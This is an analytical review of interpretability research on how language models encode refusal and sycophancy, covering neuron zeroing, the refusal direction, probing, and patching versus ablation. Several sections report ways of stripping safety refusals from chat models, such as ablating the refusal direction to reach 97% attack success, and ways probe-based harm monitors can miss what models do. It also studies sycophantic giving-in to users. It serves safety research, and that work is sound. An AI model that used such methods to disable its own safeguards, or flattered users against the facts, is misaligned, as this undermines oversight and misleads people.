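Unit 42 divides the last layer's contribution to the refusal gap by the contribution already in the residual stream to predict which models will respond to zeroing neurons. Across 13 models, this ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of zeroing neurons, and Unit 42 proposes it as a possible "safety fragility score". But Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same 39% drop with ratios of 0.62 and 0.20. Among the six models in the table, the published ratios account for only about 11% of the variation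 in the 50-neuron results, which is too little to rank models by safety.

### Sycophancy and the word "yes"

Liu and colleagues applied the method to seven other behaviors in Qwen3-4B. Zeroing the neurons selected for each behavior affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but none of the other six, which included factual recall, arithmetic and the choice of language. They propose that the method works where post-training opposes a habit from pretraining, such as complying or agreeing, and where MLP neurons carry the opposing signal.

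In a test of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, the researchers let it answer a factual question correctly, then asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The intact model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). With 20 neurons zeroed, it gave in on none. But zeroing 10 neurons also reduced the rate at which the model corrected users from 51.5% to zero on 200 prompts that asserted a falsehood.

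Liu and colleagues attribute both effects to a circuit for second-guessing, which leads the model to correct a user's false statement but also to give in when the user challenges a correct answer. The sycophancy score compares the logits of "No" and "Yes", so a simpler explanation may be that zeroing the neurons just makes the model more likely to start with "Yes". That word begins a firm defense of the right answer after "Are you sure?" but an agreement after "The capital of France is London, right?" In the published example, the model agreed in its first sentence and then explained that the capital is Paris, so, as with refusals, the opening changed but the model kept the underlying knowledge.

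Doubling the output of 10 neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. Under either explanation, this change should also make the model give in more often when a user challenges a correct answer.

Studies of other models mostly point to attention. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used the same kind of challenge on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Probes detected sycophancy in Gemma's MLP activations with up to 97% accuracy, but steering those activations along the probes' directions did little to reduce it. Steering a few attention heads in the same way, mostly in the middle layers, made the models abandon fewer of their correct answers. The share fell from 41% to 34% in Gemma and from 52% to 25% in Llama. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that a shared group of heads was enough to produce sycophancy in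 four models from two families. Disabling single MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B had mixed effects.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained about 3% of neurons instead of zeroing 20. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of sycophantic answers fell from about 90% to 50% on questions about philosophy and about language research, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. A circuit of 20 neurons therefore looks like a peculiarity of one small model. Even in Qwen3-4B, zeroing 50 neurons left the model giving in 17% of the time, down from 60%.

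### A sparse gate for refusal?

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, make a stronger claim about refusal. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, selects the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. Unlike perturbation probing, it does not take into account a neuron's contribution to the output. They chose to work with neurons partly because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by their account, explained whole tasks with 100 to 200 neurons.

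Herring and colleagues tested eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Setting the selected activations to zero reduced refusals of 100 harmful prompts by 36% to 98% in the chat models, and by more than half in six of the eight. Average accuracy on 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam stayed within one point of the original. Herring and colleagues describe the neurons as a refusal gate on top of an otherwise capable model.

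They counted refusals by keyword, however, so a warning without a standard refusal phrase would count as a lost refusal. Scores from a judge model that rated how far the answers complied changed much less, rising by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. The Llama models apparently replaced most of the lost refusals with something other than a harmful answer.

Herring and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base models. Zeroing or amplifying the selected neurons changed the topic or wording of the text but did not switch refusal on or off. They conclude that pretraining already creates a distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and that fine-tuning turns it into a sparse gate. *Model Neuroscience*, a post from their employer, Nous Research, describes alignment training as connecting an existing structure to "a behavioral gate".

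The comparison is less clear-cut than this suggests because six of the eight base models refused at most 14% of the prompts to begin with, which left few refusals to remove. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B initially refused more often, and its refusal rate fell from 35% to 21%. Amplification is a better test because a base model has plenty of room to refuse more, but the published evidence for it consists of sample answers.

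Most of the top 200 neurons in each chat model were not in its base model's top 200, so the same neurons did not simply acquire a new role. The two sets shared 17 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B, whereas two random sets would share fewer than one. In both the base and chat models, the top neurons were concentrated in the final layers. Neurons that distinguished prompts about capital cities or grammatical agreement were also concentrated there, so this pattern is not specific to refusal.

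Liu and colleagues also believe that training reuses existing neurons. They compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training and found changes above their detection threshold only in attention, with none in the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that training altered attention so that it sends a safety signal through existing neurons. This could explain why Herring and colleagues found different neurons before and after training, since attention can change a neuron's input without any change to the neuron's weights. But many MLP changes below the threshold could still matter together, and the weight-swapping results, though from other models, point to MLP weights instead.

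*Feature Drift* supports the idea of reuse with a different method. It found that some base-model features come to activate on harmful instructions after chat training, which suggests that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons learned in pretraining, although they studied hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and related effects, not refusal.

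Perturbation probing and contrastive neuron attribution both identify a small set of late neurons that strongly affects how a chat model declines a request. Their results differ on whether these neurons also determine if it declines. The number of neurons may explain part of the difference, since 0.1% of those in Qwen3-4B would be about 350, seven times as many as Liu and colleagues zeroed in their main test. The selection method may also contribute. Contrastive attribution lacks the coupling term, so it can include neurons that help later layers recognize a harmful request, and zeroing them could affect the decision as well as its wording. Applying both selection methods to the same model, with equal numbers of neurons and one judge reading the full answers, would separate these explanations. For now, the evidence that the neurons act as a template for the wording is strongest in Qwen3-4B,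 while the evidence that they act as a gate on the decision is strongest in the Qwen2.5 models.

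## The refusal direction: probing and ablation

Neurons and attention heads all act by adding vectors to the residual stream, so their combined effect on refusal may be simpler to describe than a list of the components involved. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on how strongly its residual stream points in one direction. Most later work on refusal in activations builds on this account or disputes it, and researchers usually check weight-based maps of refusal against it.

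### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction by comparing averages at a given layer and token position:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Features that vary within both groups, such as the length of a request, tend to cancel out of this difference in means, while any feature that consistently separates the groups remains, whether or not it is related to refusal. Each layer and position gives its own candidate for r, and the researchers chose among the candidates by how each one affected the model's answers.

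To test whether refusal requires the direction, they then removed it by subtracting each activation's component along r. To test whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, they added r to the activations on harmless requests.

Both tests succeeded in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Without the direction, they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier rated many more of their answers unsafe, so removing it did more than eliminate stock refusal phrases. With the direction added, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the poses could be dangerous. This suggests that the direction encodes a judgment of danger as well as a tendency to refuse.

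Removing the refusal direction from the largest model of each family changed scores on three tests of general ability by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Removing the direction did not stop every kind of refusal. When a system prompt told Llama-2-7B to avoid harmful content, the model still withheld harmful answers to 77% of requests in one benchmark after the direction was removed. Arditi and colleagues suspect that removal disables trained refusal but leaves the model able to follow an instruction. They also describe their work as an existence proof, so it does not establish whether other directions would work as well.

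### Why harmfulness is readable at so many layers

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and classifies the request by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Such probes distinguish harmful from harmless requests at many layers, partly because the two groups usually differ in vocabulary and topic, which a model represents early. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so information written in one layer often stays readable in later ones. The stream's many dimensions also make the groups easier to separate. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 prompts, a linear rule can almost always fit even random labels, so only accuracy on new prompts is informative.

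*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controlled for wording by using harmful and harmless prompts that looked alike. A probe given only surface features ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Probes on activations still separated the two groups in Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers. But the component where harm was most readable was "a readout rather than the controlling site".

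A probe can accurately detect a harm signal that the model doesn't use to decide whether to refuse. Suppose an early layer writes the same signal into two dimensions of the residual stream, and later layers use only one of them for that decision. A probe would be equally accurate on either dimension, but changing the unused one would not affect the answer. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-2, where removing the attention heads with the most accurate probes damaged refusal less than removing weights chosen by their scores.

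The authors of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* took this limitation seriously enough to withdraw an analysis of their own.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) uses a probe chosen for how well it correlated with the labels, and does not show that the probe affected the model's answers. The paper therefore reports the model's behavior but leaves the mechanism open.

A readable signal may not make a better detector than the model's own behavior. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, at the same false-alarm rate, harm probes did no better than checking whether the model refused.

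### Choosing a layer by its effect

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to pick one layer in which to study refusal. They measured how well the direction separated the two groups of prompts using Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages in units of standard deviation. They then tested whether intervening on the direction changed the model's answers to 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts.

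| Layer | Separation (Cohen's d) | Harmful prompts still refused after suppression | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Layer 7 separated the prompts best, but suppressing its direction left more than half of the refusals in place. At layer 8, suppressing the direction stopped nearly all refusals, but adding it produced none. Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10, which did best on both tests.

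The differences in separation are tiny. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the best threshold classifies about 89% of prompts correctly at a d of 2.49 and about 88% at a d of 2.39. The effects on behavior differ far more, so separation predicts poorly where an intervention will work.

Layer 10 beat layer 9 by only one prompt on these two tests, but intervening at layer 10 also disturbed the model's normal output less. Habibi and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component along the direction, which reversed the component instead of just removing it. The model may therefore have been reacting to an unusual "harmless" signal as well as to the missing harmful one.

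### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

If a model can register harm without refusing, the two steps may depend on different components. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared them in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured detection with probes on the output of each attention and MLP layer. To measure refusal, they converted the stream into word scores, as if the network ended at that point, and compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words:

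refusal writing = refusal score after the layer's output − refusal score before it

They averaged this over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a layer that favors "Sorry" equally on all prompts scores zero.

Harm was already readable in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make it more readable. Writing to the refusal direction increased in all 18 pairs for MLP layers but in only 12 for attention. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing before post-training and 64% afterward. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened the link between detecting harm and refusing more than it strengthened detection itself.

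In six models that reason before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but strong writes to the refusal direction appeared only where the answer began. A clear harm signal during reasoning therefore does not mean that the model will refuse, which is a reason for caution about probes that monitor reasoning.

The measure of writing probably favors late layers, because the residual stream is not yet in its output format in early layers. An early layer could start a refusal without raising the score of any refusal word. This bias applies to both base and chat models, so it does not easily explain the change between them. Weng and colleagues used different prompt formats for the two kinds of model in the main comparison, but MLP writing also increased in all six pairs they retested on identical inputs. The exact distribution over layers varied.

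Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, traced the link between detection heads and refusal heads, two groups of attention heads. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" or a "model". They classed heads as detection heads if their attention moved to the harmful word, and as refusal heads if their output pointed along the refusal direction while the model wrote its answer.

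The researchers then swapped only the detection heads' output between the paired prompts and measured how the refusal heads responded. In five of six models, inserting the harmless prompt's output into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' output. Inserting the harmful prompt's output into the harmless run closed 39% to 71%. Everything before the detection heads stayed the same, so a shared earlier cause cannot explain the effect.

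Other components may also detect harm, which would explain the asymmetry. Supplying the signal through these heads raises the refusal heads' output considerably, but removing it would leave the other sources in place. Llama-3-8B was an exception, with effects of only 0.7% and 18%. Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses the heads they identified.

The separation between detecting harm and refusing could also explain why a model refuses less reliably in some languages than in others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model represented harm in its middle layers along nearly the same direction in English and several Indian languages. The model produced refusals in late layers, along a different direction. The effect of adding the harm direction in the middle layers disappeared before the output.

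### Leaving layer 12 alone

A replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in July 2026 tested whether the refusal direction belongs to a particular layer. The most effective single direction came from layer 12. Removing it throughout the network gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer, across all 32 layers, also gave 97%, and doing the same without layer 12 gave 98%. Most or all of the few apparent refusals that remained were keyword-scoring errors.

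The replication concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. Its results show that refusal can be removed without intervening at layer 12. They do not establish whether refusal would survive the loss of layer 12, because the residual stream carries what each layer writes forward to the next.

Suppose five layers each add 1 to the stream's component along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the final total exceeds 2.5. If we remove the direction after every layer except the third, the total is still zero and the model doesn't refuse, because the removal after layer 4 also deletes what layer 3 added. The same would happen if layer 3 added 3 instead of 1, so we learn little about how much a layer contributes by leaving it out of the removal.

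Removing the direction at only one layer is more informative. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) did this at layer 15 of a chat model. On 64 harmful prompts, the average odds went from about 140 to 1 in favor of refusal to about 58 to 1 against. Removing the direction at all layers brought them to roughly 300,000 to 1 against. The paper also disabled the connections that contributed most to the direction, then restored only the residual stream's original component along it at layer 15. Restoring this single number per token recovered 94% of the lost refusal score. Many earlier components evidently contribute to refusal in that model, but most of their influence passes through one direction by layer 15.

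### What redundancy hides from a layer map

In the five-layer example, the five layers together supply the entire signal, but a map made by disabling one layer at a time would be blank, because the other four still total 4 and the model still refuses. A map made by copying one trained layer at a time into a base model would also be blank, as it nearly was for the Llama pair in the weight-swapping experiments.

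Removing the direction from the residual stream gives another map of which layers matter. Removing it after layer 1 deletes only 1 unit of the signal, and the model still refuses. Removing it after layer 3 deletes 3 units, and the model stops refusing because the last two layers can add back only 2. Later layers look more important because more of the signal has accumulated by then, although every layer contributes equally.

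A continuous score would show some effects that a count of refusals misses, such as the total falling from 5 to 4 when one layer is disabled. But networks can compensate for damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews cases in which backup components become active after researchers disable the usual ones. If a backup replaced 0.8 of a lost contribution of 1, the continuous score would fall by only 0.2. Refusal may have such backups too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed.

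A low score on a single-layer map is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unimportant. Perturbing groups of layers would reveal some important layers that score low individually, but it would require testing many more combinations.

### One direction or several?

Joad and colleagues also challenged the idea of a single direction. They computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, tasks the model cannot perform, and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions.

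Adding almost any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse nearly all requests, harmful or not. The wording differed, with some directions producing moral objections and others statements that the model was not human. Removal gave a different picture:

| Model | Refusals lost, direction from one type | Refusals lost, direction from all types mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |
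| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |

A shared component would explain both results. Suppose each refusal type's direction combines a component shared by all types with an unrelated component of its own, and any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding one direction then moves activations about 70% as far along the shared component as adding the shared component itself would. But removing one direction leaves half of the shared component, while removing the average of all 11 leaves only about 8%. Joad and colleagues found support for a shared component using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features recurred across refusal types, and others were specific to one type.

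The low figures for single types call for some caution. Removing the general safety direction, the closest to Arditi and colleagues' direction, eliminated only 14% of Llama-3-8B's refusals. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier results on the same model, and with Joad and colleagues' own statement that safety refusals collapsed when they removed this direction.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one was enough, and adding more brought little improvement. But different ways of computing the direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, so a sufficient direction need not be unique. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) likewise found several independent refusal directions, as well as cones of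 them.

Removing the safety direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, even when it was instructed to refuse them, but had little effect when it was instructed to refuse everything. This may be because the model needs to tell which requests are harmful to follow the first instruction but not the second, although Llama-2's behavior under its system prompt suggests that models differ.

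Wang and colleagues also looked for directions specific to this instructed refusal, but even five together did not control it reliably. They conclude that instructed refusal has a more complex geometry. Their method may partly explain the result, since they measured activations at the end of finished answers rather than at the point that determines whether the model refuses or complies.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting every answer as either a refusal or compliance. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divided the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into parts and sorted the answers into formal refusals, deflections (which change the subject or reframe the request) and neither. Removing one part in a late layer reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75% of answers. Another 15% were deflections, and 10% were neither. An intervention can therefore change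 how a model declines without making it comply, as also happens with the neurons that write to this direction.

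## Why the methods point to different places

Researchers have tried several localization methods on the Llama-3.1-8B family, so it is a good place to compare them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a version of their pruning study under a different title, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the layers their searches found. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) use attribution patching to study anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a prompt to pull a model's estimate toward it.

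| Method and study | What it changes | What it scores | Model and prompts | Location found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight swap, *Localizing Safety Alignment* | MLP weights, four layers at a time | Number of refusals | saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B; 90 harmful prompts that only the trained model refused | MLP layers 8–11 (3 refusals) |
| Pruning refusal weights, Orgad and colleagues | Weights set to zero in a run of layers | Harmfulness of answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; 150 harmful requests | Layers 11–15 |
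| Pruning harmful-answer weights, Orgad and colleagues | Weights set to zero in a run of layers | Harmfulness of answers, with refusal disabled | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; 150 harmful requests | Layers 2–17 |
| Removing the refusal direction, July 2026 replication | One direction in the activations | Attack success rate | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; 100 harmful requests | Direction taken from layer 12 |
| Weight patching, Sun and colleagues | Weights of one head or neuron | Similarity to the direction for an instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct; formatting instructions | Neurons in early layers |
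| Activation patching, Sun and colleagues | Activation of one head or neuron | Similarity to the direction for an instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct; formatting instructions | Heads in middle layers |
| Attribution patching, Owusu and colleagues | Nothing; it estimates the effect of patching | Correct answer's logit minus the anchor's | Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct; number questions | Mostly the first half of the network |

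Three rows concern refusal itself: the weight swap, the pruning of refusal weights and the removal of the refusal direction. All three point to somewhere between a quarter and half of the way through the 32 layers. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the ranges 8–11 and 11–15 (counting from 0) share only layer 11. Two of the eight possible four-layer blocks overlap with 11–15, so a block picked at random would have a one in four chance of overlapping.

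The pruning search also provides indirect evidence about layers 8–11. It repeatedly halved a range of layers while one half still reproduced the full effect, then trimmed the remaining range one layer at a time. It could end at layers 11–15 only if neither 8–11 nor 12–15 reproduced the full effect alone. Layers 8–11 also restored only 3 of 90 refusals in the weight swap, so neither experiment suggests that this block produces refusal by itself.

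The range for harmful answers is wide because pruning only the first half of the network narrowly missed the success threshold of 0.40, lowering the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.41. Pruning only the second half had no effect, so most of the weights that matter for harmful answers in this model seem to lie in the first 16 layers.

The refusal studies differ in their models, prompts and scores as well as in their methods, so the table can't show which of these causes a disagreement. The two rows from Sun and colleagues are more informative because they have the same models, prompts and score but still point to different components.

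Studies of "refusal" may not measure the same thing. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computed a direction in Llama-3.1-8B from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not. It read the activations at the fifth token from the end of the prompt in Llama, but at the last token in Qwen3-8B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish refusals from wrong answers, using questions that included some about events after the models' training data ended. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the probe worked best at layer 28, the deepest in the network, where it beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by only 2.2 percentage points. Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10 of the same model for refusals of harmful requests. Declining to guess and declining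 to help with harm may well depend on different layers.

### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation would disagree even with perfect measurements. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simple model whose single output is a weighted sum of its components' activations, with fixed weights. The sign of the output determines the model's decision.

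In a simple example, a model's output is the weighted sum of two components' activations, with both weights equal to 1. Both activations are +3 on input A, a harmful request, and −1 on input B, a harmless one. The model refuses when the output is positive.

| Input and intervention | Component 1 | Component 2 | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | +3 | +3 | +6 | Refuse |
| B, unchanged | −1 | −1 | −2 | Comply |
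| B, component 1 patched from A | +3 | −1 | +2 | Refuse |
| B, component 1 ablated | 0 | −1 | −1 | Comply |
| A, component 1 patched from B | −1 | +3 | +2 | Refuse |
| A, component 1 ablated | 0 | +3 | +3 | Refuse |

Patching either component from A into B flips the decision, but ablating either one does not. The two interventions change the output for B by

patching: weight × (activation on A − activation on B) = 1 × (3 + 1) = 4

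ablation: −weight × activation on B = −1 × (−1) = 1

Patching depends on how much a component's activation differs between the two inputs, while ablation depends on its activation on one of them. Neither effect limits the size of the other. If a component had an activation of −3 on both inputs, patching it would change nothing, but ablating it would raise the output by 3.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying component 1 from the harmful request into the harmless one causes a refusal, but copying it from the harmless request into the harmful one does not prevent a refusal. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers use both directions. Those who start from harmless prompts would conclude that this component is sufficient for refusal, while those who start from harmful prompts would conclude that it is unnecessary.

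The value that replaces an ablated activation also affects the result. Each component averages +1 over the two inputs. Replacing its activation on B with that average, instead of zero, raises the output by 2, half the effect of the patch. Ablation therefore also measures the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts when the replacement value is an average over equal numbers of each. Two ablation studies could disagree only because one used zeros and the other used averages.

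Patching finds both components in the example, and single-component ablation finds neither, because each component supplies enough contrast on its own. This does not require a backup component that becomes active after damage. Refusal could easily produce the same pattern, since there is evidence that many components contribute to it.

Weight swapping measures the difference between what the trained and base weights produce from the same input, so it misses components whose contrast comes only from their input. Sun and colleagues explain their middle-layer heads this way.

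### The theory in trained networks

Khemais tested the theory on four-layer transformers with a vocabulary of ten tokens. Each prompt listed three key-value pairs, followed by one of two markers and a final token. Depending on the marker, that token was either the key to look up or a substitute that the network had to translate back into the key before finding the value.

In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two kinds of prompt flipped the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. Ablating the weights behind that output left 57% of the answers correct. Khemais calls the layer "patch-sufficient, but far from ablation-necessary". "Far from" is a little strong, since ablation still broke about four answers in ten. But in nearly all the errors, the network used the substitute as if it were the key, so it had lost the translation step but could still look things up.

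The location a method identifies depends on whether it replaces the original value with zero or with a value from another prompt, not on whether it edits weights or activations. Khemais proves that removing a direction from a single component's output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activations that those weights read. In the trained networks, the two versions differed by less than 0.00001, while typical outputs were between 4 and 9.

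The theory treats components as independent, but ablating an attention head changes the residual stream that the following MLP layer reads, and so changes that layer's output. In one network, ablating a single head caused the network to translate keys that needed no translation on 93% of the relevant prompts. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well brought accuracy on those prompts back to 99.7%, but the network then failed to translate on 97.7% of the prompts that did need it. A researcher who ablated only the head would have wrongly linked it to the prompts that need no translation, rather than to those that do.

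Khemais also reports two results that limit the theory's practical use. Across 39 combinations of ablated components in five networks, its predictions were worse where interactions between components were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 combinations, a gap in interaction size separated good predictions from bad ones, but Khemais withdrew this rule after it failed for 9 of the 39. The theory also gives a condition that guarantees an ablation will push both inputs of a pair to the same decision. The condition held in only 10% of the cases tested, although both inputs were pushed to the same decision in 44.5%.

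These are very small networks trained on an artificial task, and Khemais describes the results of a companion test on a pretrained model as mixed. The distinction between contrast and level applies wherever components add up to an output, but it is still unknown how much of the disagreement about refusal it explains.

### When the gradient misleads

Attribution patching adds errors of its own because it only estimates the effect of a patch. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which it can miss an important component. The first occurs when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. A tiny change in the head's query then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even if a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. They fix this by recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

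In the second, a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy is to repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer after another, then average the absolute values of the results.

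Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a general formula for the error. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output score with respect to that activation, then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

This is the curvature term from the Taylor expansion, applied to activations. H includes the response of every later layer. In three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than leaving it uncorrected.

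To flag unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang compare the curvature term with the estimate itself:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It also flagged many good estimates, since only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better for components with larger effects, which are usually the ones that matter for a map.

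The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. For example, suppose the output score is 1 − e^(−a), which levels off as the activation a increases. Moving a from 0 to 1 changes the score by 0.63. The gradient alone gives an estimate of 1, and the correction lowers this to 0.5, which is closer. Moving a from 0 to 4 changes the score by 0.98. The gradient alone gives an estimate of 4, and the correction changes this to −4, which is less accurate and has the wrong sign. Dividing this move into five equal steps, and recomputing the gradient and correction at each, gives 0.86.

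Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects. These are their results for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

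The one-step correction backfired on the name task in Pythia-410M, raising the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

The results for factual recall suggest that curvature causes only part of the error. With enough steps, the corrected estimate should converge on the true effect. Integrated gradients, an older method, follows the same path and averages the gradients at many points along it. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, it left an error of 40.6%, compared with 40.7% for the five-step correction. Because these errors are so close, both methods have probably converged. If so, much of the remaining error must have another cause, such as a difference between the change assumed in the estimate and the change the patch actually makes.

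Even where the correction works, it mostly moves individual components up or down the ranking. One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task but ranked 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On the number task, the correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. These errors can easily change which heads appear in a short list, but they are less likely to explain why one study favors early layers and another favors late ones.

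None of these tests involved refusal. Zhang and Wang did not include the improved method of Kramár and colleagues in their comparison, so it is unclear which method would do better. The same correction should help first-order weight attribution, since copying weights changes them by a known amount in a known direction. For weight B in the two-weight example, adding the curvature term changes the estimated improvement from 0.84 to the correct 0.52.

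### Where a behavior is and where to change it

In a 2023 study of GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where facts were located did not predict where editing worked best. The editing method they tested was designed for middle-to-early layers, but causal tracing, which restores activations in a corrupted run, placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1–3 and 16–20.

Part of the explanation is that editing worked at almost every layer tested. On a scale where 100% means that the new answer became certain, edits averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Edit success varied so little among those layers that there was little for tracing to predict. This limits what the correlation shows about this one editing method, although Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods and measures of success.

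Another editing task in the same study resembled tracing more closely. The edit had to make the model give the true answer despite a corrupted input, rather than write in a false answer. On this task, tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. Localization and editing therefore agreed better when both involved the same change in behavior, much as patching agrees better with mean ablation than with zeroing.

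Hase and colleagues conclude that a study cannot confirm a map just by changing the components it identifies, because the same change might work elsewhere too. A convincing check also has to try locations that the map ranks low.

Researchers can also use a map to protect refusal during fine-tuning rather than to rewrite it. Wei and colleagues and Qi and colleagues got contrasting results, which suggests that this does not always work.

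### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would start with a single model. Owusu and colleagues show that a base model cannot replace its instruction-tuned version. They ranked "edges", the connections that carry one component's output into another, by how much each contributed to anchoring. The top 5% of edges in the base and tuned versions had an intersection over union of 0.47 to 0.49, compared with about 0.03 for random sets. But using the base Llama's ranking to choose edges in the tuned Llama reduced the share of the low-anchor effect they recovered from 41% to 17%.

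Within a single model, the edges for low and high anchors overlapped only slightly more, at 0.49 to 0.55, yet each set worked almost as well for the other kind of anchor. Similar overlaps can therefore accompany very different effects on behavior. A comparison should test whether the components found by one method also work in the other method's experiment.

The prompts and the score should also be the same across methods. If one study counts refusals and another measures the log-probability of the word "Sorry", a disagreement could come from the method or the score. With matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, researchers could run patching, zero ablation, mean ablation and probing on the same inputs.

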